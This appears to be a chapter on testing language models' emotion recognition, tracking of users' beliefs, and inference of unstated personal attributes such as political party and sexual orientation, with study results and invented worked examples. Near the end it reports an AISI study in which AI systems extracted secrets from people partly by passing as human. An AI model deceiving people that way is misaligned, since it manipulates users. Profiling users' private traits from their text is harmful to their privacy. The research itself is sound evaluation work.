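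Calibration is how closely the predicted values match the real ones. In this example, the mean absolute error (the average size of the errors) is 2, and the signed bias (the average of the errors with their signs kept) is +2. Testers need both, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed bias. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which concerns models' predictions of their own behaviour, reports two methods that had the same mean absolute error of 0.23 but understated the true rates by different amounts, 0.09 and 0.19 on average.

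The concordance correlation coefficient combines ordering and calibration in one number:

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar x - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances and $s_{xy}$ is the covariance, all equal to 2.5 in the example. The coefficient is 5 / (5 + 4), or about 0.56.

Real errors are less uniform than a constant error, which can be corrected by subtracting the same amount from every rating. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared four models' labels with people's across 28 emotion categories. Three of the models applied the label "disapproval" too often, by 16 to 27 percentage points, while the fourth applied it at nearly the right rate. Subtraction would not correct the errors for nervousness, where the models' judgements correlated with people's at 0.13 at most, so the models could barely predict which texts people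 would call nervous.

### Observers and the person who has the feeling

When a test item is something a person said or wrote, the tester has to decide whether to treat the observers' ratings or the person's own as correct. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared the two on recordings of people who talked for about two minutes and then rated their own feelings. Observers' average ratings had a concordance coefficient of only 0.35 with the speakers' own for valence, and didn't agree with them at all for arousal (how calm or agitated the speakers felt). OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, working from transcripts, scored 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for arousal, so it did about as well as the observers on valence and, like them, failed on arousal.

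The model did much better on the passages that mattered most to the speaker, scoring 0.8 for valence. But gpt-oss-20B had also judged which passages those were, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its judgements for obvious errors, so it may have picked the passages where the speaker's feelings were easiest to read.

Human readers aren't good at identifying a writer's emotions either. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people who had written online posts labelled their own emotions, and other people and five models then labelled the same posts. Agreement with the writers' labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did better than the human readers on most emotions. A text often contains too little information to identify the writer's feelings, as when Anna asks whether it is normal to be this tired.

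Earlier messages from the same person might help a model predict how they will feel. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, built a system that estimated how American service workers felt from texts they had written. With GPT-5, its estimates of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) had a correlation of 0.67 with the workers' own ratings and a mean absolute error of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 4.

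In trial runs with another model, the researchers supplied 15 example entries, either from the same worker or from other workers. Using the worker's own entries instead of other workers' raised the correlation only from 0.63 to 0.65, but cut the error from 0.69 to 0.59. A tester who looked only at the correlation would have concluded that knowing the person hardly mattered. The error may have fallen because the worker's own entries showed the model how that worker uses the scale. But the researchers had chosen the other workers' entries to cover all the ratings evenly, which could have misled the model about how common each rating was.

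### Appraisals: why a model expects an emotion

According to *appraisal theory*, an emotion depends on how a person judges an event, for example as unfair, uncertain or under their control. If Anna thinks her doctor should have warned her about the tiredness, she may be angry. If she doesn't know what the tiredness means and can't control it, she may be afraid. If she thinks she caused it by taking the tablets at the wrong time, she may feel guilty.

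Testers can use the theory to examine why a model predicts an emotion. They ask people to rate their appraisals of an event as well as their emotions, and have the model predict both. A model that predicts Anna will be angry but also that she will blame herself may have reached the right answer for the wrong reason. Testers can also change one appraisal, say by adding that the doctor did warn her, and check whether the model then predicts less anger.

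*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) used short stories to test three models in this way. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people 88.6% of the time when it inferred from the outcome and the character's emotion whether an event had furthered the character's goals, while people agreed with one another 86.1% of the time. So models could already reproduce people's usual appraisals of simple stories in 2024.

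People often depart from the usual appraisal. The latest version of *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. Each scenario named the emotion. The models and 72 Americans answered the same 17 appraisal questions, such as how pleasant the situation was. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the appraisals alone. On a measure where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.26 with people's appraisals and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models'. The models' appraisals varied too little within each emotion and differed too much between emotions.

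Only about four people rated each scenario, and they agreed only modestly, so some of the variation in the human ratings is noise. But the differences between individuals were fairly consistent from one half of their scenarios to the other, so not all of it is. Newer models weren't closer to people, since the appraisals from GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash varied least within each emotion. Giving the models personality descriptions made their appraisals more varied, but the descriptions that increased the variety most also moved the appraisals further from people's.

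Suppose Anna says she feels guilty about missing doses. A model that interprets everyone's guilt the same way may attribute hers to carelessness, when her daughter pays for the tablets and Anna hates wasting the money. Reassuring her about forgetfulness would not address the reason she feels guilty.

### Emotional intelligence tests

Emotional intelligence tests present a short scene and ask what the character feels or what someone should do about it. In one question, Kevin learns "out of the blue" that he will receive a promotion. The options are pride, relief, joy, hope and guilt, and the correct answer is joy. The test bases its answers on appraisal theory, in which pride follows from reaching a goal by one's own actions. Someone who assumes that Kevin earned his promotion could reasonably answer pride. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) notes that when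 people were asked to judge a model's "wrong" answers on this test, they found some of them plausible.

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) tested six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, on five emotional intelligence tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. The human scores came from the original studies of each test, whose participants were mostly students. Questions that were easier for people also tended to be easier for the models, with a correlation of 0.46.

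Several of the tests are available online, so the models may have seen the questions in training. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions, and human raters found that 88% of the new scenes didn't closely resemble any original. The model could therefore do more than repeat the published questions, but this doesn't show that it could answer unfamiliar ones. People scored 62% overall on the original tests and 63% on the new versions, but only because large differences on individual tests cancelled out. On one test they scored 93% on the new version and 69% on the original, while on another they scored 47% on the new version and 68% on the original.

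Later models have come close to a perfect score on the test with the question about Kevin. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed nine questions whose answers might reasonably depend on who is asking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 30 of the remaining 33 correctly. The researchers then added a description of the user to the model's memory. The questions were still about Kevin and other strangers, so the description should have made no difference, but accuracy fell from 91% to 80% when the user was privileged and to 77% when the user was disadvantaged. The description significantly changed the scores of 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. A test without saved memories may therefore overstate how well an assistant does when it has them.

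Models score lower on harder tests. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 480 new items in Chinese and English. In English, GPT-5 identified 60% of openly expressed emotions but only 32% of hidden ones, and no model identified more than 38% of the hidden ones. In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the colleague felt hurt, but the answer key listed dislike or dissatisfaction. The best score in English for predicting a character's emotion was 55%. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

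### Forecasting a feeling

Psychologists call a prediction of future feelings an *affective forecast*. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often base decisions on these forecasts, and that several earlier studies tested them on specific, often rare events, such as election results. In the usual design, people predict how they will feel after an event, then report how they feel once it has happened.

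The same design works for a model. Before Anna's next appointment, the tester would record the model's forecast and Anna's own, and afterwards ask her how she feels. The baselines to beat are her own forecast and a simple formula that uses only her last reported mood.

That formula can be surprisingly accurate. Hryhoryeva and colleagues also tried to predict how much the service workers' feelings would change by their next entry. In development tests, the best correlation for valence from prompting a language model was 0.47, compared with 0.52 for a formula based only on the previous rating. Someone in an unusually good mood is likely to be in a more ordinary one next time, so the previous rating alone helps predict the change. Their best system also used no text, only recent ratings and a few numbers learned for each person. The data didn't include the events between entries, so the result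 doesn't show how well a model would predict Anna's reaction to her appointment.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) asked ten models how happy or unhappy they themselves would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. The researchers worded the questions in the first person to measure the model's own link between money and feeling, rather than its prediction of a user's. The answers are neither evidence that models feel anything nor forecasts of what a person would feel.

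When each sum was presented in a separate prompt, eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly overall than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about +50 and large losses at about −25, whereas people in a similar experiment rated the two about equally strongly. The models' ratings also became only slightly stronger as the amount increased. The researchers described this with an exponent $\rho$, where a sum ten times as large produces a feeling $10^{\rho}$ times as strong. For the two models they studied most closely, $\rho$ was at most about 0.2, which means £10 would feel at most about 1.6 times as good as £1.

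When these two models rated all the sums in a single prompt, $\rho$ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. One of them now rated £10 as feeling about 9.5 times as good as £1. The preference for gains disappeared in one model and slightly reversed in the other. A model's ratings can therefore differ greatly depending on whether the tester asks about events separately or together, so a test of forecasts should try both.

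Marks and Vollberg leave asking the models about a user's feelings instead to future work. *Don't Ask* (2026) gives some reason to expect similar answers, since it found that models' numerical ratings of feelings depended little on whether the question was about the model or the user. If that is also true of feelings about money, an assistant could attribute its own skewed ratings to Anna.

### Responding to a feeling

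A model can identify a feeling and still respond badly to it, for example by assuming that a worried user wants reassurance when she wants facts. Lv and colleagues tested this by comparing models' replies in pairs. GPT-5 had some of the best scores for recognising emotions, but its replies ranked eighth of nine in English and last in Chinese. Kimi K2 ranked first in English despite lower recognition scores than GPT-5. In one scene, a woman prepared an anniversary dinner, but her husband came home late without a gift, even though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed ways to communicate. Doubao, a Chinese model, said what she had left unsaid, that she was hurt because he had remembered the birthday but not their anniversary.

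Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *PresenceBench*, tested whether telling a model about the user's state improves its replies. They described the state with percentages for readiness (capacity to take things on), flow (focus and momentum) and stability (steadiness). There were nine invented states, from "depleted", with all three at around 20%, to "peak", with all three at around 85%. Each model replied under five conditions, which the study calls arms:

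1. The model receives no information about the user's state.
2. The model receives the correct percentages and an instruction to adapt to them.
3. The model receives the same instruction with the percentages of a different state.
4. The model receives the correct percentages and detailed guidance on how to respond to someone in that state.
5. The model receives the percentages and guidance for a different state.

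The wrong-state arms are the most useful part of the design because they test whether the model used the user's state. A comparison with replies written without that information can't show this, since any extra instruction to be considerate might improve a reply. If the model used the state, its replies should also be better when it is given the correct state than when it is given a wrong one.

Two raters from outside the company compared the replies in pairs without knowing which model or arm had produced them. They could see the user's supposed state, but they gave an incorrect answer no credit for suiting it. In the table, 0.5 means no preference, a higher number means the raters preferred the correct-state replies, and an asterisk marks a result whose 95% interval excludes 0.5.

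| Model | Percentages vs no state | Guidance vs no state | Correct vs wrong percentages | Correct vs wrong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72* | 0.68* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.55 | 0.77* | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Raters tended to prefer replies from models that had information about the state, but the study didn't show that the information had to be correct. Claude's replies improved when it was given the correct percentages, but they were no better than its replies with the wrong ones. Most of the improvement may have come from the instruction to adapt. The researchers plan to add a condition with that instruction and no percentages, which would help to settle this.

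The samples were too small to rule out a benefit from the correct state. Each number in the table comes from about 30 pairs, so its margin of error is roughly ±0.16. If the true preference for the correct state were 0.58, a study would need around 300 pairs per model for an 80% chance of detecting it. Most pairs had only one rating. When both raters judged the same pair, they agreed moderately on the winner, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A fifth of the pairs came from conversations with a simulated user that sometimes invented facts.

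The raters also scored how well each reply suited an imaginary "depleted" user, but a person who is really exhausted may not want what a rater thinks suits exhaustion. All the researchers work for or own shares in Area 2 AI, the company that developed the format for describing states, which is another reason to have an independent group repeat the study with real users.

Adapting to the user's state could also do harm. Replies written with the correct guidance failed a basic safety check in 6 of 72 cases, compared with 1 of 72 for replies written without any information about the state. That difference could easily be due to chance, but one scenario shows how such a failure could happen. A user who has had headaches for several days reports sudden weakness on one side and trouble speaking, which are signs of a stroke. An assistant that believes the user is exhausted may reasonably keep its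 reply short, but it still has to tell the user to call an ambulance now.

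## Testing whether a model tracks what the user knows and believes

The *false-belief test* is the usual way to check whether someone can track another person's beliefs. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket has distinguished what Sally believes from what is true.

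A model that always names the first location would pass too, so a careful test also needs stories in which Sally watches the move. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 192 variations of twelve such stories. They differ in whether the character sees the move, whether the question mentions what the character "thinks", and which of the two places is mentioned first. People answered the false-belief questions correctly 83% of the time, so a model doesn't need to score 100% to match them.

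*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the early dispute over such tests. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new stories, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to the stories could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one classic story, a person finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 failed to account for the person being able to see the popcorn. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a broader set of theory-of-mind tests. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that models often match or beat people on tests of this type.

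Models from 2025 and 2026 handle the standard stories easily. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses stories in which two people paint a cup different colours and a third person sees only one of them do it. The order varies at random, so a model can't pass by repeating the last colour. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. Using two colours matters, because a small model scored 94% on a harder kind of belief question when the story named only one colour, and 28% when it named two.

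GPT-5 was nearly perfect on a different false-belief task in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and its own knowledge of the true location didn't influence its answers. GPT-4o did much worse on that task, despite its perfect score on the cups. *OmniToM* (2026) has models describe the beliefs in a story in more detail, and GPT-5 scored between 86 and 90 out of 100 on its false-belief stories.

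Some small changes to a story still make models fail. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini on new stories based on seven of Ullman's changes. Claude got full marks on five of the changes with reasoning on, and did worse with it off. But it scored zero on the other two, as did nearly every other model.

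In one of those stories, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The item seems to depend on the flower being in plain view when he walks in. A person might also say he would glance at the chest first, so testers should give altered stories to people before counting a model's answer as a mistake.

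### From a character to the user

Moore and colleagues call these tests "spectatorial" because the model observes a situation it isn't part of. The story also provides everything the model needs, including where the marble really is and who saw it move. An assistant, by contrast, has to work out both what Anna believes and whether it is true, and she may never mention the belief. The stories also don't test planning theory of mind, since nobody has to change Sally's mind.

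Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs, including the user's own beliefs. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. For beliefs attributed to someone else, such as Mary, the drop was only 1.6%. So the newer models could recognise that someone else held a false belief, but often failed to recognise when the user did.

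The question about the user takes the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the correct answer is always yes. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, asked ten open models this question using 18 ways of expressing a belief. They found that the models often answered whether X is true instead. When models checked the facts in their written reasoning, they answered correctly for 25.1% of false beliefs, compared with 75.8% when they didn't.

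To test whether the fact-checking caused the errors, the researchers added an instruction about it. These are the average scores on false beliefs for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain":

| Instruction about fact-checking | Accuracy on false beliefs |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Required | 37.2% |
| Optional | 56.8% |
| Forbidden | 80.7% |

The models could therefore do much more than their answers to the original question showed. "Do I believe that X?" is a strange question, and a person, too, might take it as a request to check X. Models also differed greatly. Without any added instruction, Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97% of false beliefs expressed with "believe", while the newer Qwen 3.5 35B acknowledged 33%. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the closed models behind the main commercial assistants.

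The same confusion could still harm a real user. Suppose Anna asks for help writing notes for her doctor and says she is certain that the tiredness is permanent. If the assistant replaces her belief with the correct information, the doctor won't learn why she wants to stop. Strong conviction seems to make the problem worse. The five largest models acknowledged at least 73% of false beliefs when the user claimed to be up to 80% confident, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be 100% confident.

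### Beliefs that the user doesn't state

When a request depends on what the user believes, a model has to do more than acknowledge the belief. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined records of people working with coding agents and judged about 47% of the users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents noticed and adapted to the problem in only 19.1% of those cases.

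The researchers also built a test of 390 invented situations in software, education, culture and personal preferences. The test is called SynchToM in the February 2026 version of the paper and BASIS in the current one. In an example from the paper, a programmer sees an error message about a missing package (a bundle of ready-made code) and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in an environment that can't find it, so reinstalling it won't help.

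The model receives what the user saw, the request, and zero, five or ten turns of the user's earlier attempts. It has to infer what the user believes, infer what kind of person would believe it, and propose a solution. Another language model grades each of the three answers separately against a checklist. Human experts agreed with its grades 83% to 87% of the time on a sample of 300.

In one situation, a home cook wants to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water to make soup stock, having mistaken a dipping sauce for a soup base. The small model InternLM3-8B addressed the request without correcting the mistake, suggesting egg yolk or starch to help the paste mix. GPT-5 recognised the mistake and suggested making a proper broth.

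Separate scores show that a model can get much better at solving a user's problem with little improvement in understanding the user. In the February version, ten turns of history raised GPT-5's score for solving software problems from 40 to 69, but its score for identifying the user's belief rose only from 68 to 70. The history shows which fixes have already failed, so a model may find the right one by elimination without understanding the user any better.

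Such differences do not show up in averages. On the culture items with ten turns of history, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 48 and the open model Qwen3-32B averaged 50, but Claude scored higher on solving the problem (57 to 48) and Qwen scored higher on identifying the belief (61 to 53). Qwen3-32B also judged the answers in that version and could have favoured its own, although GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro usually gave similar marks when they judged a sample.

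### Scoring one item step by step

This invented item separates the steps further. Earlier in the conversation, Anna copied out the labels from her old and new packets of tablets. The old dose was one 10 mg tablet a day, and the new dose is two 5 mg tablets a day. She now writes, "My dose has doubled and I'm exhausted. Help me ask the doctor if I can go back to one tablet."

Her dose is still 10 mg a day, and going back to one tablet would halve it. Before running the test, the evaluator writes down four criteria, each worth one point:

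- **Detection:** the assistant recognises that Anna wrongly believes her dose has doubled.
- **Cause:** it works out that she is counting tablets and overlooking their strength.
- **Correction:** it tells her that she is still taking 10 mg a day.
- **Solution:** it helps her raise the tiredness with her doctor without asking for half the dose.

An assistant may infer more than its reply shows. The evaluator therefore also asks, in a separate copy of the conversation, what Anna believes about her dose and why. Here are three possible results:

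| What the assistant does | Detection | Cause | Correction | Solution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the new tablets might be weaker, then writes the message she wanted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tells her that the dose is still 10 mg, then stops; when asked why she was wrong, blames a misprinted label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Writes a good message about the tiredness without explaining why it left out her request; when asked, knows she is wrong but not why | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

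All three assistants score 50%, but they leave Anna in different situations. The first helped her ask for half her dose. The second told her the truth but didn't help with the tiredness, and she may wonder how two tablets can equal one. The third wrote a suitable message, but she still thinks she is taking a double dose and may skip a tablet.

Replies like the third occur in real conversations. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined conversations in which users seemed to misunderstand what the assistant could do, and found that models sometimes offered an alternative without explaining why.

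The same problem affects scores for a whole test. Suppose one assistant detects the false belief in 80 of 100 items, finds the cause in 60, corrects the user in 30 and solves the task in 25. Another detects it in 50, finds the cause in 49, and corrects the user and solves the task in 48 each. Both earn 195 of the 400 points. The first detects more false beliefs but often doesn't correct the user, so instructing it to do so might help. The second corrects the user and solves the task nearly every time it detects a false belief, so it needs to detect more of them.

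Each item also needs a matching version in which the user is right. If the new tablets were 10 mg each, Anna's dose really would have doubled, and the assistant should write the message she asked for. Every situation in BASIS contains a mistaken belief, which gives an advantage to a model that always doubts the user. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that checking a question's assumptions poorly makes models worse at answering questions in general.

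Evaluators should also record beliefs that the assistant attributes to the user without evidence. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) tests how well models track two speakers' beliefs during a joint task, and counts these "unsupported beliefs" separately from beliefs the model missed. For example, a checklist that covers only Anna's dose wouldn't catch the assistant saying that she distrusts her doctor when nothing in the conversation supports it.

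### Looking for the belief inside the model

These tests infer what a model has understood from what it writes. In *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (December 2025), Kamdar instead looked for the user's belief in the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5-mini played users who believed, rejected or were unsure about 121 claims that people often get wrong, such as whether honey goes bad. Each conversation then moved to other topics for three to six turns before returning to the claim with a neutral question.

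A linear probe identified the user's belief from the activations at the end of the conversation 81.7% of the time. A simple classifier that used only the words was right 57.9% of the time, and guessing would be right a third of the time. Kamdar then blocked the model from attending to the earlier message that revealed the belief. Even a probe retrained under this condition was only 38% to 40% accurate, while a probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80%.

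The model therefore seems to look up the user's belief when needed instead of carrying it through the conversation. If larger models work the same way, an assistant could lose track of a belief once the message that revealed it no longer fits in its context window.

The experiment didn't show that the model uses this information. When Kamdar steered the activations from "the user rejects this" towards "the user believes this", the replies didn't change reliably. The directions that represented belief in different claims had little in common, so there may be no general "user believes it" signal to adjust. Another method, copying activations between conversations, often produced nonsense, which Kamdar attributed to a bug he hadn't found.

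Kamdar tested one small model with simulated users, so the failure is only weak evidence about larger assistants. But the model's size may not be the only reason it failed. Steele and colleagues changed how models with 7 billion parameters answered questions about a story character's belief by copying a small part of their activations. Those models only had to name a colour, whereas Kamdar was looking for changes in the tone and length of a whole reply, which are harder to predict and measure.

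### Does it help to ask the model?

Reasoning models may do poorly on these tests because they need a prompt to use what they infer about a user. The most direct evidence comes from Ruan and colleagues, who first asked models only for a solution, then asked them to infer the user's belief and background and use both in the solution. The second request improved most scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 13 points on average.

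That instruction also hints that the user may be mistaken, and it makes the model write more before it answers. To find out whether the content of the inference matters, the February version gave models either the correct belief and background or those from an unrelated situation. These are Gemini 3 Pro's scores for solving the problem:

| Items | Nothing added | Correct user information | Unrelated user information |
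|---|---|---|---|
| Culture, no history | 60 | 78 | 50 |
| Software, no history | 37 | 43 | 30 |
| Culture, ten turns | 73 | 78 | 72 |
| Software, ten turns | 61 | 68 | 61 |

The correct information helped, unlike in PresenceBench, where replies were about as good with the wrong emotional state as with the right one. But a description of someone's mistake is also a strong clue to the answer. Knowing that Anna thinks her dose has doubled because she counts tablets is nearly enough to solve her problem. The result shows that models can use a correct account of the user when they are given one, but an assistant has to produce that account itself.

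A prompt can also improve a model's results even when the model predicts the other player poorly. Sohail and colleagues had models play the employee in a repeated game. The employee chose whether to work or shirk, and the employer, a program that adapted to the player, chose whether to inspect. Asking the models to predict the employer's next move before choosing their own raised GPT-4.1's average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, about as high as people's. Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped Gemini by making it less repetitive.

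GPT-5 did as well as people in the same game without being told to predict anything, so some reasoning models may already take this step on their own. To test a particular assistant, an evaluator can run items like Anna's once with its normal instructions and once with an added instruction to work out what the user believes. If the assistant corrects the user in 30 of 100 items normally and 60 with the added instruction, it has an ability that it doesn't fully use by default. The twin items, in which the user is right, will show whether the added instruction also makes it correct people who aren't wrong.

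## Testing what a model infers that the user did not say

A user's messages may contain clues to facts she has never told the assistant, such as her age, how she votes or whether she lives alone. Guessing such facts from clues is called *attribute inference*. To test it, researchers collect text from people who have stated the attribute elsewhere, such as in a profile. They remove the passages that give it away and ask the model to assign a probability to each possible answer. Then they compare the model's score with the scores of a base-rate guess and of people who read the same text.

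Giveaways are hard to remove completely, since deleting "my husband" may leave "my mother-in-law" two lines later. The answer key can also make the test too easy if it comes from human readers rather than from the people who wrote the text, because it then leaves out everything those readers couldn't work out.

### Reddit posts and dating profiles

In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested several models on Reddit posts and compared the results with what human investigators could discover. *Language Models Model Us* (2024) reports that larger models did consistently better. It also describes a similar experiment in which the writers themselves supplied the correct answers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from essays that people had written for the dating site OKCupid in 2012, and asked it about one attribute at a time.

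| Attribute | Accuracy of base-rate guess | Accuracy of GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| College education | 56% | 79% |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 53% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

GPT-3.5 was about as accurate on sexual orientation as on age, but calling every writer straight would have been right 93% of the time. The model was wrong about 33% of the writers. Even if those errors included all of the 7% who weren't straight, at least 26% of the writers were straight people whom it labelled gay or bisexual.

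GPT-3.5's probabilities were more useful than its labels. The researchers measured them with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probabilities and the truth, which here runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. For sexual orientation, GPT-3.5 scored 0.42, worse than the 0.29 from base rates alone. After the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match how often each answer was true, it scored 0.18. The unadjusted score measures what a model infers unaided, but the adjusted score is a better guide to the privacy risk because someone who wants to profile people can make the same adjustment.

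When the researchers left out essays with words that indicated the writer's gender, accuracy on gender fell only from 90% to 88%. They also tested the model on student essays published too recently for GPT-3.5 to have seen them in training, and accuracy was 80%. The students were writing on set topics rather than about themselves, which may explain the drop.

### Politics from conversations about other subjects

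*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats by what they wrote about subjects such as music, cars and health. The researchers used arguments by 3,511 people who had stated their party on Debate.org, and comments by 1,992 Reddit users. Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers chose people whose comments were well received in either a conservative or a Democratic forum, then removed everything posted in those two forums. For each text, GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B guessed the writer's party and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

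Lee and colleagues report the average of the two parties' F1 scores, so random guessing would get about 0.5. A party's F1 score combines the share of the model's labels for that party that are correct with the share of the party's members that the model identifies.

GPT-4o could infer little from a single text. It scored 0.61 on Reddit texts about general subjects, where one "text" was everything a user had posted in one forum. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined each user's texts and counted only those on which the model was most confident. The same method raised the score on Debate.org from 0.62 to 0.69.

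Combining weak guesses helps because their errors partly cancel. If a model makes nine independent guesses about someone and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 73% of the time. Guesses about the same person are never fully independent, so the gain from taking the majority is smaller. A model can also improve its guesses by ignoring texts that contain no clues. An assistant that has talked to Anna for a year could infer much more about her than any one of her messages reveals.

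On Debate.org, arguments about religion were nearly as revealing as arguments about politics (0.74 and 0.75), while those about sport, music, fashion and films revealed less. GPT-4o was also more confident about texts that mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift. Some of these "general" subjects included politics, since the health debates covered abortion. But the models still did well when the researchers repeated the test without openly political texts.

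The task was easier with this sample than it would be with an assistant's users, because everyone in the sample was a partisan who had shown a preference in public, and the two parties were equally represented. A model that has to choose between two parties will also assign one to someone who supports neither. The study used human readers only to check its Reddit labels, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o is better than people at inferring someone's party.

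It does compare GPT-4o with an older technology, conventional classifiers trained for the task. The classifiers scored at most 0.61 on single Debate.org texts and 0.58 on single Reddit texts, while GPT-4o scored 0.65 and 0.62. The improvement is small, but GPT-4o needed only a prompt and the classifiers needed thousands of labelled examples.

### When people try to hide the answer

None of the people in these studies was trying to mislead the model. A hidden-information game could test the harder case where someone is. One player is told either to tell the truth or to lie about a personal fact, and others then try to infer the fact from the transcript. As an invented example, suppose each fact has two equally likely answers, and people infer the right one 52% of the time, a general-purpose model 58%, and an open model fine-tuned for the task 75%.

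Guessing would be right half the time, so 58% would be weak evidence that an assistant can tell when its users are lying, even though it beats the human score. The fine-tuned model's score would suggest that the transcripts contain clues that people and the general-purpose model missed. Testing only off-the-shelf models would therefore understate what someone with suitable training data could find out. But the fine-tuned model may have learned only how people lie in this game, so the tester should try it on a different one.

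A tester should also score truthful and lying players separately. A reader who trusts every player will judge all the truthful ones correctly and all the liars incorrectly. If half the players lie, that reader scores 50% overall, the same as random guessing.

In deduction games against a live AI opponent, the AI can get people to reveal information instead of inferring it. Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) described a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which 16,000 people played such games, with an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at extracting secrets, but they could succeed by passing for a human or by asking the right question. Getting Anna to say that she lives alone is a different skill from working it out from her messages. AISI's *What have we learnt about how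 AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that the institute's work on influence includes dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants, so "AISI found" is ambiguous unless the writer names the experiment.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

All these tests require a guess, but an assistant can also make claims about a user while doing something else. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (*The Personalization Mirage*, 2026) measured how many of those claims are over-inference. They invented 150 users with 15 attributes each and gave twelve models only three facts about each user, typically a job and a hobby or two. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the user's home. Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the twelve, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four categories. The examples here are for a software engineer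 who went climbing last weekend.

| Category | Example | Average share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Restates what the user said | You climb | 26% |
| Takes one common-sense step | You like being active | 32% |
| Applies a stereotype | Your flat is modern and functional | 11% |
| Has no basis | You keep a few plants | 31% |

Sun and colleagues count the last two as over-inference, meaning claims that the three facts didn't reasonably support. These make up 41.6% of claims on average, ranging from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for the small model Qwen3-8B. The other 58% include reasonable inferences as well as restatements, since only about a quarter of the claims restated something the user had said. A human who checked 400 of the claims agreed with Claude 95% of the time about which ones were over-inference.

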